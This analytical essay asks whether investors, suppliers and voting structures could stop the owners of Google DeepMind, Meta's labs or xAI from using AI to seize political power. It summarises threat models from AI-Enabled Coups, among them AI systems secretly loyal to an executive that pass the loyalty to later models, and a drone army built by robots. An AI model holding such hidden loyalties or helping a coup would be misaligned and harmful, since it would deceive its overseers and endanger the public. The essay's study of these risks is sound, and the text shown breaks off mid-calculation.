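# AI labs inside technology conglomerates: do outside investors, customers and suppliers restrain Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI?

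## The argument from outside dependence, and three labs it may not reach

An AI-enabled power grab is the seizure of illegitimate political or military power by one person or a small group using advanced artificial intelligence. Heads of state and generals are the obvious candidates, but some researchers add the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. According to the deterrent argument, these company leaders are restrained by their dependence on outsiders. An AI lab typically rents its computers from other firms, raises its money from investors and sells to customers who can leave. None of them would keep supporting a chief executive who set out to overthrow the government, the argument goes, and a chief executive who knew this would not try.

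This argument is stronger for some labs than for others. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI labs and xAI each belong to a much larger company that owns a great deal of computing power, has money from other businesses and runs products through which people use AI. One or two people hold most of the votes in each company. Could investors, customers and suppliers still restrain such a lab if the person in charge of it wanted to seize power? The question is about how the companies are structured, and no known evidence shows that any of the people named below plans to do this.

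### Why company leaders figure in the danger

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, gives a detailed account of the danger. It starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out decrees and workers to keep the economy going, so each group has some power to refuse. AI systems able to do the same work would make their consent unnecessary. The paper is about systems well beyond those that existed when it was written in April 2025. They would be better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and they could also control robots.

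They single out three risk factors. An institution's AI workforce could answer to its leader alone, which they call singular loyalty. AI systems could have a secret loyalty to someone while behaving properly in tests. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities that nobody else can match.

A company leader can get exclusive access to a lab's models more easily than a head of state can. Davidson pointed out in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, that a head of state would have to intervene in the lab's work to get it, whereas the company has it by default. Labs already use their models internally for months before the public sees them. Davidson and colleagues expect that executives could also demand versions without safeguards, citing reasons such as their own productivity, and that employees would struggle to stop them.

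Secret loyalty takes more steps. A chief executive first replaces human researchers with AI systems that take orders from the top, which removes the people who might have noticed what comes next. Those systems then train the next generation to be secretly loyal to the chief executive, and that generation does the same to its successors. Eventually a later system designs or runs military equipment.

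*AI-Enabled Coups* includes a scenario in which a company's AI systems take over AI research, then other mental work, then physical work, until they have replaced the entire staff. Revenue and investment run into the trillions of dollars, and the company builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones and uses them against key military and government officials. Investors only provide money in this scenario. By the time they have a reason to object, the company has built its factories and no longer needs investors.

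Davidson does not think any of this would be easy. He told AXRP that a new test on a stored copy of a model might reveal a hidden loyalty years later. A modern army would also use hundreds of different AI systems in different machines, and one company's model might never gain control of enough of them. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the number "very made up". He wondered whether it should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the government and the two risks might need adding together. The figure is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously. He said more bluntly that he saw few effective checks today on the chief executives of AI companies.

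Arms manufacturers have long had weapons in their factories, but Davidson said in the same interview that he knew of none that had used them to stage a coup. He explained that weapons need soldiers, whom the manufacturer does not command, and that armies buy from several suppliers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a market with only one or two leading AI developers would weaken the protection of having many suppliers.

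### The deterrent argument, step by step

Dependence on others has undone coups before. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where discontent with a military government spread so widely that the officers handed power back. Although they could take the capital, they needed other people's cooperation to run the country. The deterrent argument applies the same logic to a company, but earlier, while the lab is still preparing a coup.

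In its strongest form, the argument is that a lab's leader won't attempt a coup if the lab depends on other companies for money and compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. The lab would need both, perhaps for years, to train systems that outclass those of its rivals and run them in very large numbers. The other companies could stop providing them, and would have good reason to. Shares are worth something only while courts protect property, and a ruler above the law could take them. A supplier that knowingly kept a coup running would risk prosecution if the coup failed. The leader can foresee all this, and so expects that suppliers would cut the lab off halfway and that ruin and probably prison would follow.

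The argument is hard to check because the threat of a cut-off can work without anyone carrying it out. A record with no cut-offs would be equally consistent with a perfect deterrent and with nobody having tried anything that needed deterring.

A little arithmetic shows where the weight falls. Let *p* be the leader's own estimate of the chance of success, *G* the value the leader puts on winning and *L* the cost of losing. For someone who cares only about the expected result, an attempt is worth making when

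*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

Outsiders can raise *L* by ruining a leader who fails, or lower *p* by withholding what the attempt needs. But *L* is limited, because a person can lose a company, a fortune and their liberty, and not much more. Someone who valued control of a country at fifty times that loss would find a 2% chance of success just about enough to justify an attempt. The threat of ruin does little to deter such a person, so deterrence has to depend on outsiders being able to make the attempt fail.

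Few people are like that. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would act only if an easy chance came their way. If so, moderate obstacles could prevent most attempts, and outside dependence could be worth having even if it can be overcome.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a good example of a dependent lab, one that must get most of its compute and capital from outside companies. It published the prospectus for its stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud companies own the data centres and chips on which its models run. Anthropic had committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing in the future, and its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.28 billion. Roughly 80% of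 that revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, and much of it was under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic's suppliers also have other kinds of power over it. Amazon and Google are large investors in the company (Fortune, 2026) and sell their own AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the big cloud companies might favour their own products when allocating computing capacity. If Anthropic's chief executive alarmed Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the same time, the company would have trouble finding enough capacity elsewhere.

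Outsiders have used this kind of leverage on a lab at least once. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, and two of the directors who had voted him out resigned. Time attributed the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, together with venture capital firms and OpenAI's own staff, many of whom stood to lose valuable equity. The episode shows that outsiders can reverse a lab's decision within a week, but they used that power to reinstate a chief executive, not to restrain the lab as the deterrent argument requires.

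### Five conditions for an outside check

An outside commercial check is the ability of an investor, lender, customer or supplier to stop or penalize a lab's conduct by withholding something the lab needs. This definition combines several claims, and it is easy to prove the first and assume the rest, so the five conditions below separate them. They are a working test for comparing labs with very different owners and do not come from the literature.

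1. The lab needs something from outside. A company with its own data centres and a profitable business needs less than a start-up does, though "less" can still be a lot: Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned a plan by Google to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

2. An outsider can withhold it. This depends on contract terms and on who physically controls the thing in question, and large sums can mislead. Anthropic's $475 billion is money that Anthropic has promised to pay, much of it regardless of how much computing it uses. The promise ties the customer to the supplier. Whether the supplier may switch the machines off is a separate matter.

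3. The outsider notices in time and is willing to act. A hidden loyalty is hard to notice by design. Ambition that grows by degrees is hard to notice too, and Davidson and colleagues think the likeliest culprit is someone who at first wants only a moderate amount of power. As for willingness, estimates in Fortune put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $135 billion to $160 billion in June 2026. An investor with that much at risk has every reason to watch closely, and a strong reason to hope that the worrying signs mean nothing.

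4. The lab cannot replace it in time. Anthropic has more room for error than smaller labs, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, because it has spread its computing over Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. Good business practice of this kind weakens each supplier's hold. There are limits, since a contract for capacity is no use until the data centre has permits and electricity.

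5. The loss reaches the person who decides. A collapse in the share price hurts every shareholder, but only shareholders with enough votes can dismiss the person responsible. A rich founder may also be able to absorb a loss that would finish a hired manager.

A particular check works only if all five conditions hold for it. But one working check is enough to put a lab under some restraint, so a supplier's failure to meet the conditions proves little if a customer or a lender meets them. To conclude that nothing commercial restrains a lab, one would have to show that at least one condition fails for every outsider that matters.

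The argument from outside dependence does not fully hold even for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated from the prospectus that the company had about $131 billion on hand, enough to last for some time if investors turned away. He also concluded that a special share leaves its founders largely in charge for as long as enough of them stay. Anthropic therefore differs from labs inside conglomerates in degree, and a finding that outsiders could not stop Alphabet, for example, would not mean that they could stop Anthropic.

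### The three integrated groups

Vertical integration means that one company owns successive stages of a business, which in AI are chips or data centres, then models, then the products that reach users. An integrated group is a company that owns an AI lab together with much of its compute, funding and distribution. Davidson and colleagues recommend the opposite, "vertical disintegration", as one way to spread decisions over more companies. They would encourage separate firms to adapt models and sell access to them, and would discourage AI companies from designing their own chips. The recommendation takes up one line and a footnote, and they offer no evidence on how much difference it would make.

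Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its in-house research group, in 2023. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholder votes. Alphabet designs AI chips, runs a worldwide network of data centres and owns Google Search, YouTube, the Chrome browser and the Android operating system. It is thus one of the outsiders Anthropic depends on, but it also owns a competing lab, which it supplies with chips, money and users.

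Meta reorganised its AI work into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded the company and still runs it, holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp give Meta's models an audience of billions, and advertising on them pays for data centres. But Meta still relies heavily on chips from other companies, and its apps reach most phones through Apple and Google.

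xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, was an independent start-up until recently, and it changed shape twice in a year. In March 2025 Elon Musk, its founder, joined it to X, the social network formerly called Twitter. In February 2026 his rocket company SpaceX took over the pair, in a deal that valued the whole at about $1.25 trillion. The result, in Musk's words, was a "vertically integrated innovation engine", as City AM's *Musk’s SpaceX swallows xAI ahead of mega IPO* reported. SpaceX also owns the Starlink satellite internet network and rents out computing capacity, to Anthropic among others. Its shares began trading in June 2026.

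SpaceX's takeover of xAI shows how integration can weaken outside investors' check on a lab even when they keep a stake. A month earlier, according to City AM, xAI had raised $20 billion from investors, the kind of funding a dependent lab has to keep seeking. SpaceX then paid for xAI entirely in shares. Investors in a lab that needed their further funding became shareholders in a much larger company, where Musk held 85.1% of the votes by the time of the filing described in Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*. Their stake was still valuable, but they had less say over the lab.

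### Owner, chief executive or head of the lab

"The leader of an AI company" can mean any of three people, and the same outside pressure would affect each of them differently. A controlling owner has enough votes to elect the board and decide shareholder matters. A hired chief executive runs the company for as long as the board allows. The head of the lab directs the research and probably understands the systems better than the other two, but someone else sets the lab's budget and allocates its computers.

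Alphabet separates these roles. Page and Brin hold voting control, Sundar Pichai is the hired chief executive and Demis Hassabis heads Google DeepMind. At Meta, Zuckerberg is both controlling owner and chief executive, and others run the labs under him. Musk has combined the roles most fully, since he controls and runs SpaceX and led xAI himself before the takeover.

Belonging to a conglomerate ought to make it harder for a head of lab to grab power alone. The parent company can take away the chips, cut off the budget or dismiss the person, and it has people inside who may notice something odd. A hired chief executive faces a similar risk from the owner. Neither restraint applies to a controlling owner, and the more of the business the owner's company does itself, the fewer outsiders can refuse to cooperate. The deterrent argument is therefore hardest to apply to controlling owners.

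An owner would still need employees' help, at least for now. In the AXRP interview, Davidson thought the staff best placed to plant a secret loyalty were those who carry out the last stages of training, which shape a model's values and personality, ideally working with the colleagues who test for hidden aims. An owner without those skills would have to recruit such staff or wait until AI systems could do their jobs. Employees who refused would be a real obstacle. In 2023 OpenAI's staff showed this kind of power in support of a chief executive, when most of them threatened to leave after the directors fired Sam Altman, and he was reinstated. But employees are insiders, and they can block an owner by refusing only as long as the lab needs people to do the work.

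## What theories of dependence and corporate control predict

Sociologists, economists and political scientists developed theories of dependence and power before AI labs existed. Most of these theories imply that a controlling owner who brings chips, money and users into one company has fewer outsiders to fear. But they also offer some support for the opposite view, because an owner with a bigger company has more to lose.

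### Power as the other side's need

Nobody is simply powerful, as the sociologist Emerson argued in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). A person has power over somebody in particular, and how much depends on what that somebody needs. Take two parties, A and B, which may be people or organisations. B depends on A more if B badly wants something that A can grant or refuse, and less if B can get it elsewhere at a bearable cost. Emerson set A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A:

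*P*(A over B) = *D*(B on A).

One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. If only one lender will deal with the builder, that lender can more or less dictate terms. When another lender opens, the first loses power even though it has not changed. Emerson did not specify exactly how need and alternatives combine, so the equation gives the direction of an effect but not its size.

A lab that builds its own data centres needs as much computing as before but has another source for it, so cloud companies lose some power over it by Emerson's definition. Outside investors also lose some power over a lab when its parent company can pay the lab's bills from its other profits.

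Dependence usually runs both ways, though, and Emerson thought that each side keeps its power over the other even when they are equally dependent. Two companies that need each other badly can each exert a great deal of control over the other. He also treated power as a potential that becomes visible only when one side demands something the other doesn't want to give. Years of friendly dealings between a lab and its chip supplier would therefore be weak evidence of who would win a serious dispute.

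Emerson listed four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal. The weaker party can learn to want less of what the stronger party provides. It can find other sources, as a company does when it integrates vertically. It can make the stronger party want something in return, as Anthropic has done, in effect, by letting Amazon become a large shareholder with an interest in the lab's survival. Or it can join with others in the same position, as in Emerson's example of organised labour, so that the stronger party has no one else to deal with.

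Outsiders who deal with an integrated group would mostly have to act together to restrain it. A single advertiser or parts maker matters little to so large a company, though advertisers together may provide most of its revenue. But they would have to agree that something was wrong and act at about the same time, and each would be tempted to leave the burden to the others.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

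Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argued that a company might buy a supplier, rather than sign a contract with one, because no contract can cover everything. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer, and the book sells better than expected. If the contract does not mention a further print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart called this power a residual right of control, the owner's right to decide everything about an asset's use that the contract has not given away. A publisher that bought the printing plant would acquire that right, and the printer could no longer refuse to print more copies.

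Few contracts can cover a coup in much detail. A lab's agreement with a cloud company will set out terms for prices and breakdowns, and perhaps for unlawful use in general. It is unlikely to state what happens if the lab's chief executive starts replacing the safety staff with AI systems that take orders only from the lab's leadership. The owner of the data centre would then decide, within the law, how to respond, and if that owner is the lab's parent company, no outsider makes the decision.

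The theory identifies who could refuse, but gives little reason to expect that even an outside owner would. In Grossman and Hart's model, the two sides can bargain freely once the unexpected has happened, and they always reach the deal that is best for them jointly. Ownership affects only how they share the gain, so the printer who owns the press still prints the extra copies, but gets a better price. A cloud company that behaved like this would sell its consent. The deterrent argument depends on a company that refuses at any price, because the harm would fall on people who have no part in the bargain. Fear of prosecution or conscience might produce such a refusal.

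*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the idea to employees with an example set on a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a special cuisine. The only customer, a tycoon, would value the meals at 240, so the training is worthwhile overall, but nobody can write a reliable contract for it beforehand. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An even three-way split gives him 80, less than the training cost, so he doesn't train. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable and the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon. An even split then gives him 120, so he learns the cuisine. People who need an asset for their work therefore have a reason to please its owner.

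By this logic, engineers in a rented data centre have most reason to please the cloud company, but once the lab's owner buys the building, they have more reason to please that owner. An owner can also choose whom to dismiss, whereas a customer who dislikes how one engineer behaves can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Hart and Moore regarded this as the crucial difference between owning a firm and being its customer. Likewise, outside suppliers cannot remove one dangerous executive from a lab. They would have to cut off the whole lab and lose the revenue it brings them, which must make them slower to act.

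The yacht story depends on the chef having nowhere else to use his skill. Hart and Moore assumed that "there are no other yachts cruising nearby". An owner's power to shut an AI researcher out of its lab matters less if three rival labs would hire her tomorrow. That power would matter more if only a few groups had enough chips for the work she wants to do.

Wanting to own everything isn't necessarily a sign of bad intentions. Hart and Moore also showed that it is better for one person to own assets that are useless without each other, such as the yacht's galley and its hull. With separate owners, more people must agree before anything happens, each takes a share, and everyone has less reason to invest. Chips, data centres and models fit this description fairly well. But the deterrent argument relies on there being another person who must agree, which the economists treat as a source of waste.

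Ownership also has limits in this theory. Grossman and Hart noted that a company may need its lender's permission to sell a machine pledged as security for a loan, and that a government can take property by force. They also noted that an owner cannot make a binding promise to interfere in a subsidiary only when interference would help, because residual rights are by definition the ones nobody managed to write into the contract. A lab that sells itself to a larger company on a promise of independence therefore keeps only the independence that the contract specifies.

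Grossman and Hart assumed that an outsider could in principle obtain by contract any audit that an owner can order. On that assumption, ownership alone does not make a parent company better able than an outside supplier to notice trouble in its lab. They allowed that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right, in which case an outsider who did not ask for an inspection when signing would have to rely on what the owner chose to reveal.

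### Money that nobody outside has to approve

A company that needs new capital must explain its plans to potential investors. Bankers and analysts study those plans, and the price investors will pay for the company's shares or bonds reflects what they think of them. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, observed that managers who fund projects from the company's own cash avoid this scrutiny and the risk that nobody will provide the money. He thought managers had reason to prefer internal funding because growth puts more resources under their control and tends to raise their pay.

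Jensen defined free cash flow as the cash left over after a company funds every project worth more than it costs. Company accounts use the same term for cash from operations minus capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres). The two measures can differ widely. A group that puts all its cash into data centres reports no free cash flow in its accounts, but if half of those data centres will never pay for themselves, it spent plenty of free cash flow in Jensen's sense.

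His main example was the oil industry after the price rises of the 1970s. The ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. Their managers kept exploring for oil even though the returns did not cover the cost of capital, and they bought businesses they knew little about, with Mobil going into retailing and Exxon into office equipment. Takeovers, or the threat of them, eventually forced companies to sell assets, cut spending and return cash to shareholders. Phillips and Unocal were among those that did so under threat.

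Jensen gave takeovers this role because he expected competition to be weak in new lines of business and in very profitable ones. He thought a company's internal controls and the threat of a takeover mattered more in those cases. A controlling owner weakens both, because nobody can buy the company against the owner's wishes and the owner elects the board that is supposed to oversee the managers. Debt is harder to escape, since lenders who are not paid their interest can take even a founder's company to bankruptcy court.

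On this theory, outside scrutiny should return when a conglomerate runs short of cash. Jensen noted that fast-growing companies with good projects but no spare cash have to raise money from the markets regularly. An integrated group whose data centres cost more than its other businesses bring in would have to do the same, and to that extent would resemble a dependent lab. But investors in Jensen's account look for waste. They would object to a data centre that lost money, but nothing in the theory suggests that they would object to a profitable one that its owner planned to use for harm.

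The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to dissatisfaction with an organisation, leaving it (exit) and staying to complain (voice). Exit includes customers who stop buying and employees who resign, while voice includes anything from a letter to a shareholder vote. The deterrent argument relies mainly on exit. But although a company loses revenue when a customer leaves, its cash does not change when a shareholder sells to another investor. Heavy selling lowers the share price, which hurts the company most if it wants to issue new shares or pays its staff in them.

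Voice may be weak for the same reason. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* models Hirschman's idea as a game in which an organisation's leaders can prevent harmful departures by choosing a policy that members like better. Members who have a voice receive a share of the joint gain from preventing those departures, so there is little to bargain over if the departures would hardly hurt the leaders. A small shareholder in a cash-rich company with a controlling owner is in roughly this position, unable to win a vote or do much damage by selling.

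Hirschman also worried that easy exit can deprive an organisation of its best critics, because those who care most about its decline may leave first. This could happen in an AI lab if the researchers most alarmed by an owner's conduct resign one at a time. The owner would lose some skilled people but keep those least likely to object.

### Rulers who do not need taxpayers

Political scientists describe something similar in countries that live off oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes the rentier state, whose government gets much of its income from foreigners, usually for a natural resource, while few of its people help to produce that income. According to historians of early modern England and France, monarchs who tried to raise taxes met demands for representation. A ruler with oil can avoid these demands by keeping taxes low, and can also spend the money on patronage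 to keep people content or on security forces to control unrest. Ross cites research finding that the discovery of oil in Kuwait and Qatar made their governments less accountable to merchants.

An integrated group fits this description if advertising profits replace the oil and outside investors replace the taxpayers. The comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the original. Ross quoted a dissenter, John Waterbury, who argued that heavy taxation in the Middle East had produced revolts but little pressure for democracy. Investors, too, may supply money for years and ask only for a return. Advertising is also a less secure source of income than oil, because it lasts only as long as users keep coming and advertisers keep paying.

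Ross reviewed hundreds of later studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015). They mostly suggest that oil helps autocrats to stay in power, although a significant minority of scholars consider the pattern a statistical artefact. Whether oil also undermines democracies is much less clear. If the parallel with companies holds, this evidence suggests that money from inside the company would help a controlling owner to stay in control, not that it would tempt the owner to seize a country.

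Drago and Laine applied the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an online essay series. They argued that states and companies look after ordinary people because people's work brings in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power by voting or rebelling. AI that does the work would remove the first reason, and AI used for surveillance and in autonomous weapons could remove the second. Labs would become "the new rentiers", collecting payments from every business that had replaced its workers. Drago and Laine were mainly concerned with mass poverty and neglect, not a coup. But the deterrent argument would fail under the condition they feared, in which a powerful organisation no longer needs most people's cooperation. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explored a related outcome in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), in which human-level AI concentrates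 the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He called it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but severe one.

Their own examples show that income of this kind doesn't determine how a ruler behaves. They compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person, citing the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear for their survival. Norway also avoided the usual problems, but it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. For a company, the equivalent would be a strong board or firm legal limits in place before the money arrived.

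### What a larger company has to lose

The theories so far mostly concern how many outsiders an owner needs. But integration can work against the owner by increasing how much those outsiders could take away.

A conglomerate has more business to lose than a lab that sells only AI. Even if its lab needed no outside chips or money, advertisers could leave its social network over the lab's conduct, phone makers could drop its apps, and governments could cancel contracts with divisions unrelated to AI. In Emerson's terms, each business the owner adds gives it something else it wants from other people.

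The owner may also have a larger personal stake than the founder of a dependent lab. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed the conflicts that arise when a company has outside shareholders and lenders, and who bears the cost of them. A founder who damages her company bears the loss in proportion to her share, so one who owns a tenth bears a tenth of it. Founders of dependent labs often sell shares repeatedly to pay for computing. A founder whose older business already made money may have been able to keep more. This will not be true in every case, and a large stake in a small lab can be worth less than a small stake in a giant company.

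Integration also tends to move dependence further up the supply chain. A company that stops renting computers has to buy chips. If it designs its own, it needs a factory that can make them, and the factory needs specialised machines from another company. Data centres need land, permits and electricity. Emerson insisted that each relation must be understood as part of a network. A company that leaves one supplier can end up more dependent on the next. For example, it may have had four or five cloud companies to choose from, then find that only one or two factories can make its chip.

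Upstream suppliers' power takes effect more slowly than that of a cloud company, which can switch machines off immediately. A chip factory can refuse to deliver more chips, but those already delivered will keep running, possibly for years, and the factory has less opportunity to see what its customer does with them. Electricity is an exception unless the group generates its own, since a data centre needs a constant supply. Whether an upstream supplier's refusal would come soon enough depends on how much more computing the owner needs to achieve its aim.

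### A founder's possible loss

These arguments pull in opposite directions, and a small calculation can show how. Imagine a founder called Maria. She owns 13% of an integrated group worth $2 trillion, and her shares carry enough extra votes to give her control. Hart and Moore's distinction between a right to control assets and a right to the profits from them applies to her exactly, since she has sold most of the profits and kept the control. She is wondering whether to use the group's AI to seize power. Her expected private loss is

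*q* × *a* × *L*,

where *q* is the chance that outsiders act in time to hurt the company, *a* is her economic share of it, and *L* is the resulting fall in its value. (In the earlier inequality, *L* stood for everything a leader could lose. Here it covers only the company's value.) If *q* is 0.2 and *L* is $500 billion, her expected loss is 0.2 × 0.13 × $500 billion, or $13 billion. The other shareholders can expect to lose $87 billion between them, but they cannot outvote her.

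The table compares Maria with the founder of a dependent lab worth $60 billion who, like Maria, owns 13%. The founder's suppliers are likely to act, and her lab would be worthless if they did. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | *q* | *a* | *L* | Expected private loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent lab | 0.8 | 0.13 | $60 billion | $6.2 billion |
| Maria's group | 0.2 | 0.13 | $500 billion | $13 billion |
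| Maria's group, with outsiders almost powerless | 0.05 | 0.13 | $500 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Maria's group, with only a little damage | 0.2 | 0.13 | $100 billion | $2.6 billion |

Maria is a quarter as likely as the other founder to face any action, but her expected loss is about twice as large. Integration has lowered *q* and raised *L*. Her *L* is a little over eight times the other founder's, so her expected loss would be smaller only if her *q* fell below about 0.1. Integration therefore weakens deterrence only if it reduces the outsiders' chance of acting by a larger factor than it increases the damage they could do. The theories do not settle whether it does, because none of them gives a value for *q* or *L*.

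The dollar amounts are a poor guide to how much each owner fears outsiders, though. If outsiders act against Maria, she loses $65 billion of her $260 billion fortune and keeps $195 billion. The founder of the dependent lab has an 80% chance of losing everything she owns. Most people would find that founder's position far more frightening, even though the sum is smaller. It might be fairer to compare expected losses as a share of each fortune, which are 5% for Maria and 80% for the other founder. On that measure, the conglomerate's extra business does much less to deter its owner.

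The calculation also leaves out prison, which does little to distinguish the founders because both would risk it. Deterrence depends on Maria's own estimate of *q*. If she is overconfident and puts it at 0.02, she calculates an expected loss of $1.3 billion, whatever the outsiders can actually do.

### If success made money or partners irrelevant

The sum assumes that Maria will still care about her share price afterwards, which is reasonable if she fails. If she succeeds, she controls the courts and the treasury, and a fall in her company's value no longer hurts her much. The sum should therefore count only the cases in which outsiders act and the attempt fails. If outsiders act 20% of the time but defeat her in only half of those cases, the expected loss that matters to her is $6.5 billion. The sum also leaves out the prize, *G* in the earlier inequality.

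Partners could become irrelevant even before Maria wins. *L* is large today because the group needs customers, staff and suppliers, and would be worth much less without them. As AI systems take over the work, she would lose less if these partners left. In the scenario from *AI-Enabled Coups*, in which a company's robots build its factories, she might eventually lose almost nothing. This gives her a reason to wait, behaving impeccably while outsiders can hurt her and making her attempt once they no longer can.

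The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which later became part of *The Intelligence Curse*, counters that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, would make capital more important by replacing workers. Capital here includes factories and data centres as well as money. Drago and Laine likewise expected powerful companies to keep trading with one another for land, energy and computing. An owner with extraordinary AI but too little electricity would still have to trade with an energy company, which could refuse. An integrated group that already owned many of these assets would have a head start, but it would depend on others for the rest until it could build them or take them by force.

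## Share votes, boards and charters: who can overrule the controlling owner

Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta but has 60.6% of the votes (CNA, 2026), much like Maria, the invented founder who controls a company with a 13% stake. Other investors together own more than six times as much of Meta as he does, but they cannot outvote him.

Meta's dual-class shares give Zuckerberg more voting power than his stake in the company alone would. Class A shares, which anyone can buy on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, while Class B shares, nearly all of which he owns, carry ten. Gerut (2026) explained in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that a Class B share becomes a Class A share when he sells it, so outsiders cannot buy the extra votes.

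Suppose a founder owns a fraction *e* of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, while everyone else has one-vote shares. The founder's fraction of the votes is

*v* = 10*e* / (1 + 9*e*).

An economic share (*e*) of 13.4% gives a voting share (*v*) of 60.7%, almost exactly Zuckerberg's reported figure. The founder keeps a majority of the votes as long as *e* stays above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. The control wedge, the gap between an owner's share of the votes and share of the company's economic value, is about 47 percentage points at Meta.

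Non-voting shares can also widen the gap between a founder's share of the votes and share of the equity. If a company gives every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they hold, the founder can sell all the new ones without losing any votes. The smallest equity stake that carries a majority of the votes then falls by half, to about 4.5%. Google distributed non-voting shares in 2014, and Meta plans to do the same.

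### Who can dismiss whom

Elon Musk has the largest voting majority of the controlling owners. Axios reported before SpaceX's listing that he held 85.1% of the company's votes. An earlier report, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026), put him at roughly 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, a gap of about 37 points.

The listing itself can have reduced Musk's share of the votes only slightly. SpaceX planned to raise up to $75 billion at a valuation of $1.75 trillion, which would add about 4.5% to the number of shares. The new shares carry ordinary voting rights, so they would add no more than 4.5% to the votes. Musk would still have about 76% of the votes based on the lower figure, or 81% based on the higher one. SpaceX may have issued more shares since then to buy other companies, but it would have to issue a great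 many to reduce his share to half.

Musk has more votes than Zuckerberg but a smaller gap between his voting power and his economic stake. Both votes and stake affect how far an owner can be deterred, because votes determine whether anyone can overrule him and the stake determines his share of any loss. If Musk still owns about 42% of SpaceX, each dollar of value the company loses costs him about three times what a dollar of lost value at Meta costs Zuckerberg.

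The chief executive of each company has enough votes to replace the board that has the power to dismiss him. Nasdaq also relaxes its rules for a "controlled company", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. Such a company needs neither a majority of independent directors nor independent committees to set pay and choose board candidates. Meta qualifies but keeps its committees fully independent, according to Fintool's *Charles Songhurst*, a profile of a Meta director. SpaceX would also qualify, based on the figures above.

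In Meta's *Schedule 14A* (2026), the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, the board described 11 of its 12 candidates as independent. "Independent" here means only that a director doesn't work for the company and has no other tie to it that would compromise the director's judgement. Zuckerberg, the twelfth candidate, had enough votes to elect or reject every candidate.

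Musk and Zuckerberg can each replace the board without anyone's agreement, but Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have a majority only when they vote together. To replace Alphabet's board, either founder would need the support of the other or of many outside shareholders. They have worked together since the 1990s, though, and each might well trust the other too much to be an effective check.

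Sundar Pichai, the hired chief executive, can also delay the founders and alert outsiders, though he cannot overrule them. The board can dismiss Pichai, and Pichai can dismiss Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab. An improper order from the founders would normally pass through both men, and either could refuse it or warn other people. The founders could then have the board replace the two men. That would take time, and it would attract attention because an American listed company must promptly disclose that its chief executive is leaving.

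### How Meta's other shareholders voted

In May 2026 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal to give every share one vote. According to Boardroom Alpha, the proposal came from the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, and suggested phasing out the extra votes within seven years. The board opposed it, arguing that the existing structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

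The official count in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed two days after the meeting, was 1,312,681,056 votes for the proposal and 3,647,675,248 against, so 26% of those votes were in favor.

If all the Class B votes were cast against the proposal, about 85% of the other votes supported it. The 342,307,492 Class B shares present or represented at the meeting carry 3,423,074,920 votes, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's. He cannot have cast them in favour, because the proposal received only 1,312,681,056 votes in favour. Subtracting the Class B votes from the total against leaves 224,600,328 votes against from everyone else.

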